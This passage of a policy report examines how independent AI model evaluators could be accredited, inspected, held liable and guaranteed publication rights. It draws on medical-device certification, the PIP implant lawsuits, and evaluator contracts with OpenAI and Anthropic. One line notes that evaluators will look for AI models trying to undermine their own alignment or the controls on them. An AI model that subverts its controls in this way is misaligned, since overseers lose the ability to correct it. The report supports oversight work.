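It is harder to say whether devices have become safer. The European Commission notes that there has been no major safety crisis since the new law, but reliable figures from before the reform are scarce, and crises are too rare for a few years without one to prove much. The Commission also found that supervision of notified bodies remains uneven between countries. Its *Executive Summary of the Evaluation* (2025) credits the law with stronger safety requirements but finds the costs disproportionate, especially for small manufacturers, and reports that fewer devices are available.

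### What accreditation tests

Designation gives a notified body legal permission to certify devices. Accreditation is a separate process in which a recognised body, usually a national one, checks that a tester is competent and impartial. Under Regulation 2017/745, a notified body can submit an accreditation certificate with its application. The authorities must consider the certificate, but they still have to carry out the joint assessment.

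Accreditors work from international standards published by two organisations, ISO and IEC. Four of them could apply to AI evaluators:

| Standard | Who it covers | What the accreditor checks | Closest match in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing and calibration laboratories | Staff skills, equipment, choice of methods, records and the uncertainty of results | A team that measures a model's hacking skills |
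| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection bodies | Inspectors' competence, consistency and impartiality when the work relies on professional judgement | A team that judges whether a developer's safeguards are adequate |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Bodies that certify products | Whether someone who did not do the evaluation makes the final decision, and whether the body avoids advising its clients | An organisation that certifies a model against a published standard |
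| ISO/IEC 42006 | Bodies that certify AI management systems | Auditors' knowledge of AI and how they plan and carry out audits | An auditor of a developer's risk procedures |

An accreditor normally reads the tester's procedures, interviews staff, watches them work and returns at intervals. A laboratory also has to compare its results with other laboratories' where it can, for example by measuring the lead in identical water samples. Accreditation covers a stated list of activities, so a laboratory accredited to test water cannot claim accreditation for its toy tests.

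Accreditation does not necessarily make a tester independent. ISO/IEC 17025 requires a laboratory to manage threats to its impartiality, but the laboratory can belong to the company whose products it tests, so a developer's own evaluation team could qualify. ISO/IEC 42006 covers auditors who check whether a company has suitable policies, responsibilities and risk assessments for AI, rather than testers of its models. A company could therefore pass such an audit and still release a dangerous model.

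### Why good procedures do not guarantee a valid test

Suppose an evaluator gives a model 200 multiple-choice questions on virology. The evaluator's staff are well qualified, they log every answer, and another team that repeats the test gets the same score. The evaluator could pass an accreditor's inspection on all these points. But the score may be weak evidence of whether the model could help a beginner grow a virus, because a beginner would also need practical advice when experiments go wrong. A test can be reliable, meaning that it gives consistent results, without being a valid measure of that ability.

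ISO/IEC 17025 requires laboratories to show that their methods suit the intended use. A chemist can do this by testing a sample that contains a known amount of lead, but nobody can supply AI evaluators with a frontier model whose ability to help a terrorist is already known. Evaluators can plant an ability in a model, but this is only a partial substitute. They can also compare test scores with the results of trials in which people attempt a harmless version of the task, although such trials are slow and expensive.

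An accreditor can therefore check more easily whether an evaluator did what it said it did than whether the work was worth doing. Accreditation may do harm if customers mistake a certificate for evidence that a model is safe, or if evaluators keep using an outdated test because an accreditor approved it. The certificate should name the tests it covers and expire quickly when methods change.

### Whether inspection improves auditors' work

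The best evidence that inspections improve auditors' work comes from the PCAOB, the American audit regulator. It inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and most others at least once every three years. Its inspectors select some of a firm's audits, often the riskier ones, and examine the files to see whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion.

*Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compares the auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States. These companies all needed an audit that met American rules, but some countries refused to let the PCAOB inspect the auditors. Auditors the PCAOB could inspect more often warned that a client might fail and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulated earnings. Countries that admit inspectors may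 differ from the others in ways that also affect audits, so the comparison cannot fully isolate the effect of inspection.

In *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, DeFond and Lennox (2017) avoided much of this problem by following the same audit firms over time. They compared how each firm changed after inspectors criticised its work with how other firms changed in the same period. As an invented example, suppose a criticised firm's share of adverse opinions on clients' controls rises from 4% to 7%, while the share at other firms rises from 4% to 5%. The general trend explains one percentage point of the increase, and inspection may have caused the other two.

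The study found that when inspectors reported more faults in a firm's audits of internal controls, the firm later issued more adverse opinions. The increase included clients whose accounts were wrong, which suggests that the auditors had become more accurate and were not simply trying to look strict. Audit fees also rose, as one would expect if auditors were doing more work.

Both studies concern an inspector with legal powers and established auditing standards, and AI evaluation has neither. They also can't rule out that auditors improved mainly in the areas inspectors examine. Still, they support the idea that a tester paid by its client will do better work if someone else regularly checks that work. Together with the surprise back-checks in Gujarat, they support inspecting AI evaluators more strongly than the European reforms do, because there is no comparable measure of how those reforms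 affected quality.

### Tiered accreditation and an auditor of auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose that the AI evaluation community set up an accreditation programme with tiered certifications, endorsements for specialisms and real penalties. Their "auditor of auditors" would be a separate non-profit modelled on the PCAOB, and the government would have the final say over its standards.

Tiered accreditation could help avoid a shortage like Europe's. A new evaluator could start with standard tests through the public interface and qualify later to examine internal documents or models without safeguards. If ten evaluators can each test six models a year, but only four are accredited when a law begins to require it, capacity would fall from 60 models a year to 24. Legislators should therefore ensure that enough evaluators are accredited before they make accredited tests compulsory, and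 give existing evaluators provisional status while they wait. A delay of 13 to 18 months might be tolerable for an artificial hip, but a developer could release three or four new models in that time.

A programme run by evaluators also has a weakness, because they would be setting their own standards. If it were voluntary, evaluators who disliked the rules could leave, just as developers could leave an opt-in clearinghouse. Clinica reports that Team-NB lost members after it made them sign a code of conduct, though mergers and closures explain some of the losses.

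The oversight body should do more than read files. It could recheck some audits, as in Gujarat, and design a few tests of its own to catch evaluators that made little effort. Inspection teams could include experts from several countries, as they do in Europe, which would make it harder for one government to protect a local evaluator.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers fund independent checks on the quality of audits. If developers could withdraw their funding after an embarrassing report, the inspectors would face the same pressure as the evaluators they inspect. The PCAOB avoids this by collecting compulsory fees, mostly from listed companies. A compulsory levy on developers would give an AI oversight body similar protection.

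### Inspecting evaluators before testing standards exist

Critics of early accreditation can point out that nobody has agreed on what makes a good test of a frontier model. PCAOB inspectors can check an audit against detailed auditing standards. Without comparable standards, an AI inspector who thought a test was poor might only be expressing a preference. Brundage and colleagues themselves say that standards for how developers should work with evaluators are nascent, and that the two highest of their four proposed levels of assurance are not yet feasible.

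But inspectors don't need an agreed test to find many kinds of bad work. Of the three most common faults that the joint teams found in notified bodies, weak evidence of staff qualifications and poor sampling of files had little to do with how to test a hip. Inspectors of AI evaluators could begin with similar questions:

- Competence: do the people who ran the test have relevant experience, and did they have enough time and computing power?
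- Records: do the logs identify the exact model and settings, and do they support the published result?
- Changes: did the evaluator soften a finding after the developer read the draft, and did it record a reason?
- Conflicts: what else does the developer pay for, and has anyone on the team worked for it or owned its shares?

These checks would catch invented results, unqualified staff and undisclosed payments, but not a bad test used by an honest, well-organised evaluator. Until better standards exist, a certificate should therefore state only that the evaluator passed checks on its competence, records and conflicts of interest. Until then, the oversight body could also publish disagreements between evaluators about methods and require each evaluator to explain why its test suits the risk in question.

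The oversight body could also borrow the journalists' method. It could alter an openly available model to give dangerous help under certain conditions, then pose as a small developer and ask several evaluators for a quotation. Some might promise a good result or offer to leave out awkward tests, which would be grounds for a penalty even without an agreed standard. This would work less well for evaluators that test only the largest developers' models, since they know all their potential customers.

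## The PIP breast implant lawsuits and liability for careless certification

Regulators can inspect a careless certifier, and the people it harmed can sue it. Thousands of women have sued the German testing company TÜV Rheinland (a separate company from the TÜV SÜD of the Brumadinho case) over breast implants made by the French firm Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). TÜV Rheinland certified PIP's quality system while PIP was filling many of the implants with unapproved industrial silicone. French courts contradicted one another for ten years before the highest civil court confirmed that TÜV Rheinland had been careless. Courts have disagreed just as widely about the liability of ship classification societies, so it is hard to predict what an AI evaluator would owe the victims of a model it had cleared.

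### What TÜV checked and what it missed

PIP chose TÜV as its notified body. From 1997 TÜV approved PIP's quality system, meaning its procedures for designing, making and checking implants. TÜV also certified the implant design in 2004, after breast implants had moved into the highest risk class. The design file named a gel from the American supplier Nusil, but from October 2002 PIP also used a cheap, unapproved one. French health inspectors discovered this in March 2010, and PIP went into liquidation two weeks later. Its founder, Jean-Claude Mas, received a four-year prison sentence. About 300,000 women worldwide had PIP implants, according to the medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin. With PIP in liquidation, TÜV was the obvious solvent company to sue.

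TÜV audited PIP 13 times and gave notice of its visits. Its auditors reviewed documents, questioned staff and followed sample batches, but did not take implants from the production line to test what was in them. When PIP's employees heard that an audit was coming, they hid the unapproved gel. They also removed their purchases of it from the computer records.

However, they left the records of the approved gel alone. According to a 2023 ruling by France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation (*Pourvoi n° 21-14.843*), PIP bought none of that gel in 2004. It made about 20,000 implants that year, as many as in the three previous years combined. TÜV's auditors checked the purchasing department that November and did not notice the lack of gel purchases.

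TÜV argued that the comparison was harder than it sounds. PIP made several kinds of implant and bought seven other gels from the same supplier. An auditor would have had to pick out the right gel, work out how much the implants needed, and allow for old stock and cancelled orders. These difficulties would excuse missing a small shortfall, but not a whole year in which PIP bought none of the right gel.

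### The Schmitt ruling and the German courts

Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and later had them removed. She claimed €40,000 from TÜV, arguing that it would have discovered the fraud if it had checked delivery notes and invoices. Under German law, she had to show that TÜV had broken a contractual obligation or a rule meant to protect people like her. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's highest court what the law on medical devices required of a certifier.

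The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017) held that certifiers exist to protect patients, but had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read the manufacturer's business records. If evidence suggested that a device might not comply with the rules, however, the certifier had to take every step needed to meet its obligations. National law would decide whether patients could claim compensation, but it could not treat their claims worse than similar domestic ones or make them impossible in practice.

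If certifiers have to investigate only after they see a warning sign, they have less reason to look for one. TÜV's position was weaker because its auditors admitted that they had checked PIP's purchasing department. If they had never opened the department's records, they could have said they knew of nothing suspicious. A law that imposes this kind of duty therefore also needs a list of minimum checks. A good check for PIP would have been to compare its raw materials with its output, as the European Commission advised in 2013.

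Before the Schmitt ruling, every German court to consider the question had cleared TÜV, according to the National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*. In June 2017 the Federal Court of Justice also rejected Schmitt's claim, because the lower court had found no warning signs that would have obliged TÜV to do more. But in February 2020, in a health insurer's case, the Federal Court held that the rules for notified bodies protect patients, so a careless certifier can be liable to them. It sent that case back to a court in Nuremberg to examine the facts.

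### Ten years of French appeals

The French cases went back and forth:

1. In November 2013 a commercial court in Toulon held TÜV liable and awarded about 1,700 women €3,000 each while experts assessed their injuries.
2. In July 2015 the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence overturned this. It held that TÜV had "fulfilled its obligations", as DW's *German TÜV 'not at fault' for faulty implants* (2015) reports. In principle, the women now had to repay the money.
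3. In October 2018 the Court of Cassation quashed the Aix ruling. According to a government reply published by the Assemblée nationale, the appeal judges had failed to ask whether PIP's accounts would have revealed the shortage of approved gel.
4. In February 2021 the Aix court decided a different group's claims and held TÜV liable for implants sold since April 2001. The Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021) described this as the first appeal ruling against TÜV. In May a Paris appeal court also held TÜV liable, but only from September 2006. TÜV's lawyer told Le Quotidien du Médecin that the Paris decision contradicted a January ruling from Versailles.
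5. In May 2023 the Court of Cassation upheld the finding that TÜV had been careless, but quashed both courts' decisions about the period for which it should pay.

The argument over dates was about when TÜV's carelessness began to cause harm. The Cour de cassation accepted that an unannounced visit would have exposed the fraud. But 2001 was too early, since PIP was not yet using the unapproved gel and the auditors could not have spotted the missing purchases until November 2004. In the Paris case the court found 2006 too late, because there were already warning signs in the purchasing records in 2004. On this reasoning, TÜV's carelessness would not have caused the harm from a bad implant sold in 2003.

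The judges sent the unresolved questions to the appeal court in Lyon. TÜV Rheinland pointed out in *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) that Lyon's decisions could be appealed again. The Court of Cassation has since kept to its position on liability. In *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025) cite two 2024 rulings that a certifier could be liable for failing to make inspections that might have revealed the defect.

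Individual awards have been modest. In February 2023 the Aix court awarded 13 women an average of €16,555 each, according to Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023). The Court of Cassation has also allowed compensation for anxiety, and has allowed women outside the EU to be compensated because people there also trust the CE mark.

A certifier can be careless even when the manufacturer deceives it. TÜV has always said that PIP deceived it, and the criminal courts agreed that it was a victim of the fraud. TÜV also said that its job was to verify PIP's procedures, not to test the finished implants. But a competent check would have exposed the fraud.

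The Paris case also concerned independence. According to the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023), auditors from a French sister company of TÜV played down the faults they found, recommended keeping the certificate and grew steadily closer to PIP. TÜV's appeal listed some of the evidence the Paris judges had relied on: two auditors had handled the financial side of the certification, the sister company had advertised training on how to prepare for American inspections, and one auditor had joined a course at PIP, which earned PIP a 31% discount. TÜV argued that most of this happened after 2006 and proved nothing. Each item is minor, but together they fit the accountants' descriptions of familiarity and self-interest threats.

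### How courts have treated ship classification societies

Three rulings on ships reached different results:

- The Nicholas H: a surveyor from the Japanese society NKK let a cracked ship sail with temporary repairs, and it sank about a week later. In *Marc Rich v Bishop Rock* (1995), Britain's House of Lords assumed that the surveyor had been careless but held that NKK owed the owners of the cargo no duty. International rules already divided the risk between shipowners and cargo owners, who were insured, and the judges feared that liability would make societies defensive.
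- The Erika: in 2012 the French Court of Cassation upheld RINA's conviction for pollution and its liability to the victims. An oil-spill treaty shields people who provide services to a tanker from most claims, but the court found that RINA had been reckless and so lost this protection.
- The Prestige: Spain sued the ship's society, ABS, in New York. In 2012 a federal appeal court left open whether a society could owe a coastal state any duty. It rejected the claim because Spain lacked the evidence to show that ABS had been reckless and had thereby caused the wreck.

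The disagreement comes partly from the different kinds of harm. The owners of the Nicholas H's cargo had lost insured goods, whereas PIP's patients had suffered bodily harm and the manufacturer was bankrupt. English judges are more willing to protect people from injury than from loss of property. In *Perrett v Collins* (1998), the Court of Appeal held that an inspector who had approved a home-built aircraft owed a duty to a passenger hurt when it crashed.

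It also matters where the certifier's job comes from. European law required a notified body's approval in order to protect patients, so it was easy to conclude that the notified body owed patients a duty of care. In the Nicholas H case, the judges were reluctant to add a new duty to a bargain that the shipping industry and governments had already negotiated.

The courts also saw different evidence. French judges could use the findings of criminal investigators, who had recovered PIP's purchase records and questioned the auditors, while the German courts in Schmitt's case had found no warning signs. The standard of fault also differed. Ordinary carelessness was enough to make TÜV liable, whereas Spain tried and failed to prove recklessness.

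### What an AI evaluator owes the public today

No special body of law covers an AI evaluator's liability to third parties, so a claimant would have to rely on general rules about negligence and false statements. Courts have not yet applied these rules to a frontier model evaluation.

A claim for bodily injury would be the most likely to succeed. Many American courts accept that someone who does safety work carelessly for one party can be liable to others who are physically harmed as a result, for example if those people relied on the work. In *Hanberry v Hearst* (1969), a woman had slipped in new shoes that carried a magazine's seal of approval, and a California court let her sue the publisher. An evaluator that publicly vouches for a model's safeguards might be in a similar position. Claims for purely financial loss are usually harder to win. In *Caparo v Dickman* (1990), the House of Lords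 held that a company's auditors owed no duty of care to investors who bought its shares.

A new EU product liability directive applies from 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of carelessness, but its list of liable businesses does not include independent testers. Claims against testers would still depend on national law.

The Schmitt ruling suggests that a European court would be more likely to find that an evaluator owed a duty of care if a law meant to protect the public required the evaluation before release. It is less clear whether a voluntary test, summarised in the developer's own system card, would create one. Courts would also have to decide whether a criminal's misuse of the model breaks the link between the evaluator and the harm, and whether a disclaimer can bind victims who never read the report. Government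 institutes might be able to claim immunity.

### What liability would achieve

Liability gives an evaluator a reason to be careful that does not depend on the developer's approval. People harmed by a bad test don't want evaluators to be lenient, and the developer cannot stop them from suing. A lawsuit can also force an evaluator to disclose its records, as the PIP investigation did with TÜV's work.

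But victims can recover only what the evaluator and its insurers can pay. A victims' lawyer told Le Quotidien du Médecin in 2018 that compensating 400,000 women at €15,000 each would cost €6 billion. That claimant-side estimate is almost seven times the €878 million of equity recorded in TÜV Rheinland's *Unternehmensbericht 2025* (2026). Most AI evaluators are far smaller than TÜV Rheinland, and an AI catastrophe could cost far more.

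An evaluator with few assets also has less incentive to be careful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that extra testing costs €200,000 and cuts the chance of a €1 billion disaster by one in a thousand. The testing would save the public €1 million on average, five times its cost. But an evaluator with €5 million can lose no more than that, so the testing would reduce its own expected loss by only €5,000, and the evaluator would save money by skipping it.

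Causation would be harder to prove against an AI evaluator than in the PIP case. PIP needed TÜV's certificate to sell its implants, while a developer can often release a model despite a bad report. Suppose there is a 70% chance that a careful evaluator would have found a dangerous ability, a 60% chance that the developer would then have fixed it, and a 60% chance that the attacker could not have got the same help elsewhere. Each step is more likely than not, but the chance of all three is only about 25% (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6), so careful testing would probably not have prevented the attack.

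Careful evaluators might also refuse to test the riskiest models, which need testing most, and leave them to firms with little to lose. Others might narrow their questions. One commenter told the NTIA that if auditors can be liable for false assurance, AI audits should stay as close as possible to a yes-or-no inquiry. An evaluator can confirm with little legal risk that a developer ran the 20 tests it promised, but the public also needs to know whether those were the right tests.

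### Caps and compulsory insurance

A cap on liability would make the risk of testing easier to bear. A 2009 EU directive lets governments limit what they recover from a ship classification society after paying for harm its carelessness caused. The limit can't be lower than €4 million for death or injury, or €2 million for property damage, and no limit applies to gross negligence. For AI, a cap could be a multiple of the fee. If an evaluator charged €500,000 for a test and the cap was ten times that, a 1% chance of paying the full €5 million would add €50,000 to the cost of the work, or a tenth of the fee.

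A cap leaves most of a catastrophic loss uncovered, so the developer should remain liable for the harm its model causes. The developer decides to release the model and earns most of the money, and it should not be able to use a favourable evaluation to pass the blame to a small non-profit.

Compulsory insurance would ensure that the evaluator could pay damages up to the cap. European law already requires notified bodies to be insured unless their government accepts the liability. Insurers can also charge careless evaluators higher premiums, though at first they would have few past claims to base them on. In 2025 TÜV Rheinland set aside €216 million for pending lawsuits and recorded an equal claim on its insurers. It is unclear how much of this, if any, concerned PIP, but without insurance the bill would have exceeded the company's profit for the year.

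PIP's insurer, Allianz, tried to cancel the company's policy because PIP had lied about the gel. An appeal court upheld the cover, but only for operations in metropolitan France and Monaco, and rejected claims from two women who had received their implants in Italy and Canada, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin. A policy for AI evaluators would need to cover harm in other countries, and to pay victims even if the evaluator had misled the insurer. Such cover may be hard to buy. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to settle insurers' pending requests about excluding AI risks. They are concerned with insurance for developers, but evaluators could have the same difficulty.

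### Limiting liability to serious fault

Another option is to make evaluators liable only for gross negligence or false statements. This would protect a competent team that honestly missed a new kind of danger, which matters while nobody agrees on what a good test is. But it might excuse a lapse like TÜV's, since a court could decide that failing to compare two sets of records was careless but not grossly negligent.

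False statements are easier to judge. If an evaluator reports 500 attempts to break a safeguard and its logs contain 50, a court can see the problem without deciding what good testing requires. The evaluator's liability for such a statement should be uncapped. It should be liable for ordinary carelessness only if it skips basic checks, such as confirming that it tested the version of the model the developer plans to release, and this liability should be capped and insured. It should not be liable for its honest judgement of how dangerous a model is.

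Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for good-faith safety research and auditing, provided auditors follow established best practice. They want to avoid a "liability gap", in which victims have nobody to claim compensation from. The condition is sensible, but a regulator, not the evaluators, should approve the list of required checks and update it as methods improve.

The protection should also cover claims by the developer, because evaluators may find it safer to be lenient if developers can sue over an honest but unfavourable report. An evaluator that reports a danger could hear from the developer's lawyers within days, while one that wrongly clears a model may face a lawsuit only years later, if anyone can prove that the clearance led to harm.

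## Publication rights in contracts between AI developers and evaluators

A developer can block an unfavourable report without suing if its contract lets it stop the evaluator from publishing. Contract terms that OpenAI released in 2025 required evaluators to get its written approval before publishing. AEF-1, a standard written by a network of evaluation organisations called the AI Evaluator Forum, allows a developer to protect confidential details but not to remove bad results. In autumn 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic began letting evaluators work inside their companies, and the terms that one evaluator has published fall between OpenAI's 2025 terms and AEF-1.

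### Clauses that decide what the public reads

Several parts of a contract affect whether a finding becomes public:

- Confidentiality: what the evaluator must keep secret, and for how long.
- Review and approval: a right of review lets the developer comment on a draft, while a right of approval lets it block publication.
- Redaction: which passages the developer may remove, and on what grounds.
- Timing: how long the developer may take to respond.
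- Ownership: whether the results belong to the evaluator or to the developer.
- Termination: whether the evaluator may still publish if the contract ends early.

A right of approval can mislead the public even if developers seldom use it. Suppose evaluators test ten models and find a serious danger in three. If developers block two of those three reports, the public sees eight reports, and only one describes a serious danger. The share of dangerous models appears to be 12.5% instead of 30%, although every published report is accurate.

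### OpenAI's contract terms

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes "illustrative excerpts" from the company's agreements with organisations that test models before release. One excerpt lets the evaluator use its results for non-commercial research and academic publication, provided it reveals no confidential information without permission and OpenAI approves the text in writing first.

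The excerpts define confidential information broadly enough to include the evaluator's own results and the terms of the agreement. An evaluator that lost a dispute over publishing a finding therefore could not show readers the clause that prevented publication. In some cases the evaluator keeps the right to use its results, while in others OpenAI licenses that right back to the evaluator, which suggests that OpenAI owns the results.

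Another excerpt is less restrictive. Confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets, and researchers may publish non-commercial work without approval if the results come from a version of the model that anyone can use. An evaluator could therefore repeat a test after the launch and publish the new result. That would not work for tests of a version without safeguards, because the public never gets that version. Two years is also a long wait, since a developer may release several more models in that time.

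The excerpts set no deadline for OpenAI's answer, list no grounds for refusal and provide no appeal, though the full contracts may do so. The more generous excerpt permits disclosures required by law, so it would not stop an evaluator from obeying a statute that required publication.

OpenAI described similar terms in its answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a group that campaigns on AI risks. Evaluators could publish after a review and possible redactions, but they needed prior approval to publish results from pre-release red-teaming. OpenAI also had the final say over what went into its system cards, though it showed evaluators its summaries of their work beforehand.

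OpenAI said that it reviews drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and pointed to reports by METR, Apollo Research and the security firm Irregular that were published after such reviews. Of these two grounds, accuracy is the one a developer could interpret more broadly. A developer should be able to correct the name of a model version, but whether a safeguard "held up well" is often a matter of opinion, and readers want the evaluator's opinion.

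Some unfavourable opinions reach the public. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risks of automating AI research and published its view that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other faults, it found that a staff survey Anthropic relied on provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. Anthropic deserves some credit for allowing this, but readers cannot tell from published criticism how much stayed private.

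### Developers' reasons for reviewing reports

Developers have good reasons to read a report before it comes out. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the information behind the company's safety work could help malicious actors, and that some is commercially sensitive, such as details of its computing power and training. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' own association, wants outside assessments to be secure as well as rigorous. Evaluators with deep access may also see customers' conversations, which the developer has a duty to protect.

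People outside the industry accept that some details are too dangerous to publish. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* argues for openness, but UK AISI, the British government's institute, summarises it as also favouring "selective disclosure", in which evaluators would withhold sensitive material on biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats, and methods for bypassing safeguards. Keeping test questions secret also keeps them out of models' training data.

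These reasons mostly justify removing details, not conclusions. An evaluator can report that a model helped with a dangerous experiment without printing the instructions, or that a safeguard failed without printing the prompts that defeated it. The term "trade secret" needs more care because, like "proprietary", it can be read broadly. The number of chips a developer used for training might be a trade secret, but a failed safety test is not one, even if publishing it would embarrass the developer.

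An outsider who sees the full text can check whether a developer redacts too much. METR (2025) examined the redactions in an Anthropic report on sabotage risk and found them justified on balance and accurately marked. For a later report on the model Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave METR (2026) the unredacted original, and METR judged the redactions against four criteria, including scope. Both were Anthropic's own reports, so these redactions do not show how it would treat an evaluator's report. Such a check also misses anything that was never in the full text. In reviewing Anthropic's case on automated research, METR did not assess whether the company was right to leave non-public evidence out of the report.

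### What AEF-1 requires

SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks and helped to write AEF-1, has explained how it applies each part of the standard:

- Access and resources. SecureBio asks for a version of the model as close as possible to the one the developer will release, and for another without safety filters or safety training. It discloses which versions it received, and tells readers if its access was too limited to judge something important.
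- Conflicts of interest. SecureBio accepts no funding that depends on its results and lets no developer control its work. It sometimes charges companies for the cost of a test, and always discloses whether it did.
- Analytic autonomy. SecureBio chooses its methods and controls the analysis and wording of its public reports. The developer sees the report in advance and can point out confidential business information.
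- Transparent methods and results. The report describes the tests, tools and settings, the results, how long SecureBio had the model, and whether any limits affected its judgement.
- Sensitive information. SecureBio withholds hazardous material and protected intellectual property. Developers have no authority to redact results in order to hide a model's performance or an unfavourable finding. If SecureBio does remove something, it indicates whether the removal materially affects its conclusions.

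SecureBio can only ask for access and then disclose what access it received. The rule on unfavourable findings is stronger because it takes a decision away from the developer. SecureBio also publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's where disclosure is appropriate, so readers don't have to rely on the developer's summary.

However, an evaluator's policy binds a developer only if the contract contains it. SecureBio tests OpenAI's models, and the terms OpenAI published in 2025 would have let the company refuse approval for reasons that AEF-1 forbids. SecureBio may have negotiated better terms, or OpenAI may not have used that power. Readers can tell which is true only if the evaluator may publish the relevant clauses.

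The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) lists three early adoptions: SecureBio's principles, a mental health evaluation by Transluce, and METR's frontier risk report of May 2026. All three adopters are evaluators, and they report on their own compliance. An accreditation body could check those reports, as inspectors check accountants' files.

### The open letter on embedded evaluators

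*Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* is an open letter about evaluators who work inside a developer with access similar to its senior staff's. It followed public calls for such arrangements in September 2026 from the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and from Elon Musk. The calls were unusual because the leading developers' chief executives rarely support one another in public, according to *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (Ough, 2026).

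More than 100 people signed the letter, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Several signatories run evaluators that would benefit from stronger terms, though they signed in a personal capacity. The letter asks developers to accept at least these conditions:

- Editorial control. Evaluators decide what their reports contain. Developers may not own or govern them, have other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on the findings.
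- Several evaluators. Developers bring in more than one organisation and encourage them to publish their disagreements, both with one another and with the company's staff.
- Contact with the board. Evaluators can speak promptly and without a filter to the company's board and other oversight bodies.
- Limited redaction. The developer has a limited time to request cuts, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security or public safety.
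- Protection from retaliation. Evaluators have reasonable protection against lawsuits meant to punish them, and funding they can count on even after an unflattering report.
- Access. Evaluators can use the same systems, data, tools and offices as senior employees who assess the same risks, and can talk to staff one to one. Customers' sensitive data is an exception.

A right to contact the board addresses one of the problems at Vale, whose certifiers answered to the business they were checking. An evaluator who finds a flaw shortly before a launch should not have to report it only through managers who want the launch to go ahead. But board members can know about a danger and keep quiet, so this right cannot replace publication.

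### What the companies have put in place

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access", and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Whether Accenture meets the letter's first condition depends on how much other business it does with Anthropic.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI looking for attempts by models to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them. Apollo insisted on the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

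Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of its six-week project in enough detail to compare them with the letter:

| Issue | The letter's condition | The pilot's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Editorial control | Full | Transluce's, subject to redactions and a ban on results from internal-only models |
| Grounds for redaction | Five listed interests | Intellectual property and "other non-public information" |
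| Access | Like that of senior staff | Selected models, tests and records; OpenAI decides on further requests |
| Contact with the board | Prompt and unfiltered | Disputes start with OpenAI's staff, but Transluce can go to the board's safety committee if that fails |
| Payment | None that depends on findings | None, though OpenAI covers computing costs |

These terms are better than a bare right of approval. Transluce can reveal which requests OpenAI declined and whether its restrictions affected the conclusions, and the safety committee will receive the unredacted findings. Transluce will also use AEF-1 to document the conditions it worked under. But "other non-public information" could describe almost anything an embedded evaluator learns. Transluce will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, and the public report will include none of its findings about that model.

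Critics say that OpenAI promised more access than it gave. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had offered "employee level" access and that researchers thought the programme fell far short. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners, since nobody had forced OpenAI to act, but concluded that the programme did not meet the pledge Altman made on 12 September. Transluce also describes its own access as not comparable to an employee's. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027.

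### A dispute over an unfavourable result

Suppose an evaluator called Harrow runs ten tests on an unreleased model. In one of them, Harrow holds 60 long conversations in which it tries to get help with writing malware, and the safeguards fail in 18. The model does well on the other nine tests. The developer asks Harrow to delete the malware result because the prompts would help attackers and because the developer has since added a new filter.

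Under an approval clause like OpenAI's, the developer does not have to prove either point. Harrow can publish the nine good results, which would be true but misleading, or publish nothing. It cannot explain what is missing, since both the result and the contract are confidential. If the contract lets Harrow publish results from public models, it can repeat the 60 conversations after the launch, but by then people will be relying on the safeguards.

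Under AEF-1, as SecureBio applies it, Harrow considers the developer's two arguments separately. Harrow withholds the prompts because they are hazardous, but the developer may not remove the failure rate of 18 in 60, which is an unfavourable finding. The new filter is relevant, so Harrow states which version it tested and, if there is time, tests the filtered version with new prompts. If the safeguards now fail in 3 conversations out of 60, Harrow publishes both results. The public then learns that the filter helped, which is also better for the developer than an unexplained gap.

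Suppose, however, that Harrow also wants to report that the failures began after the twentieth message, and the developer objects that this reveals how its safeguards work. The detail might be a trade secret, or the objection might be an excuse. Under AEF-1, as SecureBio describes it, developers can identify confidential business information, but SecureBio names nobody to settle disagreements about it.

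### A narrower right to redact

A contract could deal with such disagreements as follows:

1. The developer may ask for cuts only on the letter's five grounds. A test score or an overall conclusion never counts as a trade secret.
2. It has 14 days to make its requests, and if it misses the deadline Harrow may publish.
3. Harrow marks each cut, gives the ground for it and states whether it weakens the evidence for the conclusion.
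4. If they disagree, a neutral arbiter reads the full text and decides within ten days. Harrow can publish the undisputed parts in the meantime.
5. Harrow may publish this clause, and its right to publish survives the end of the contract.

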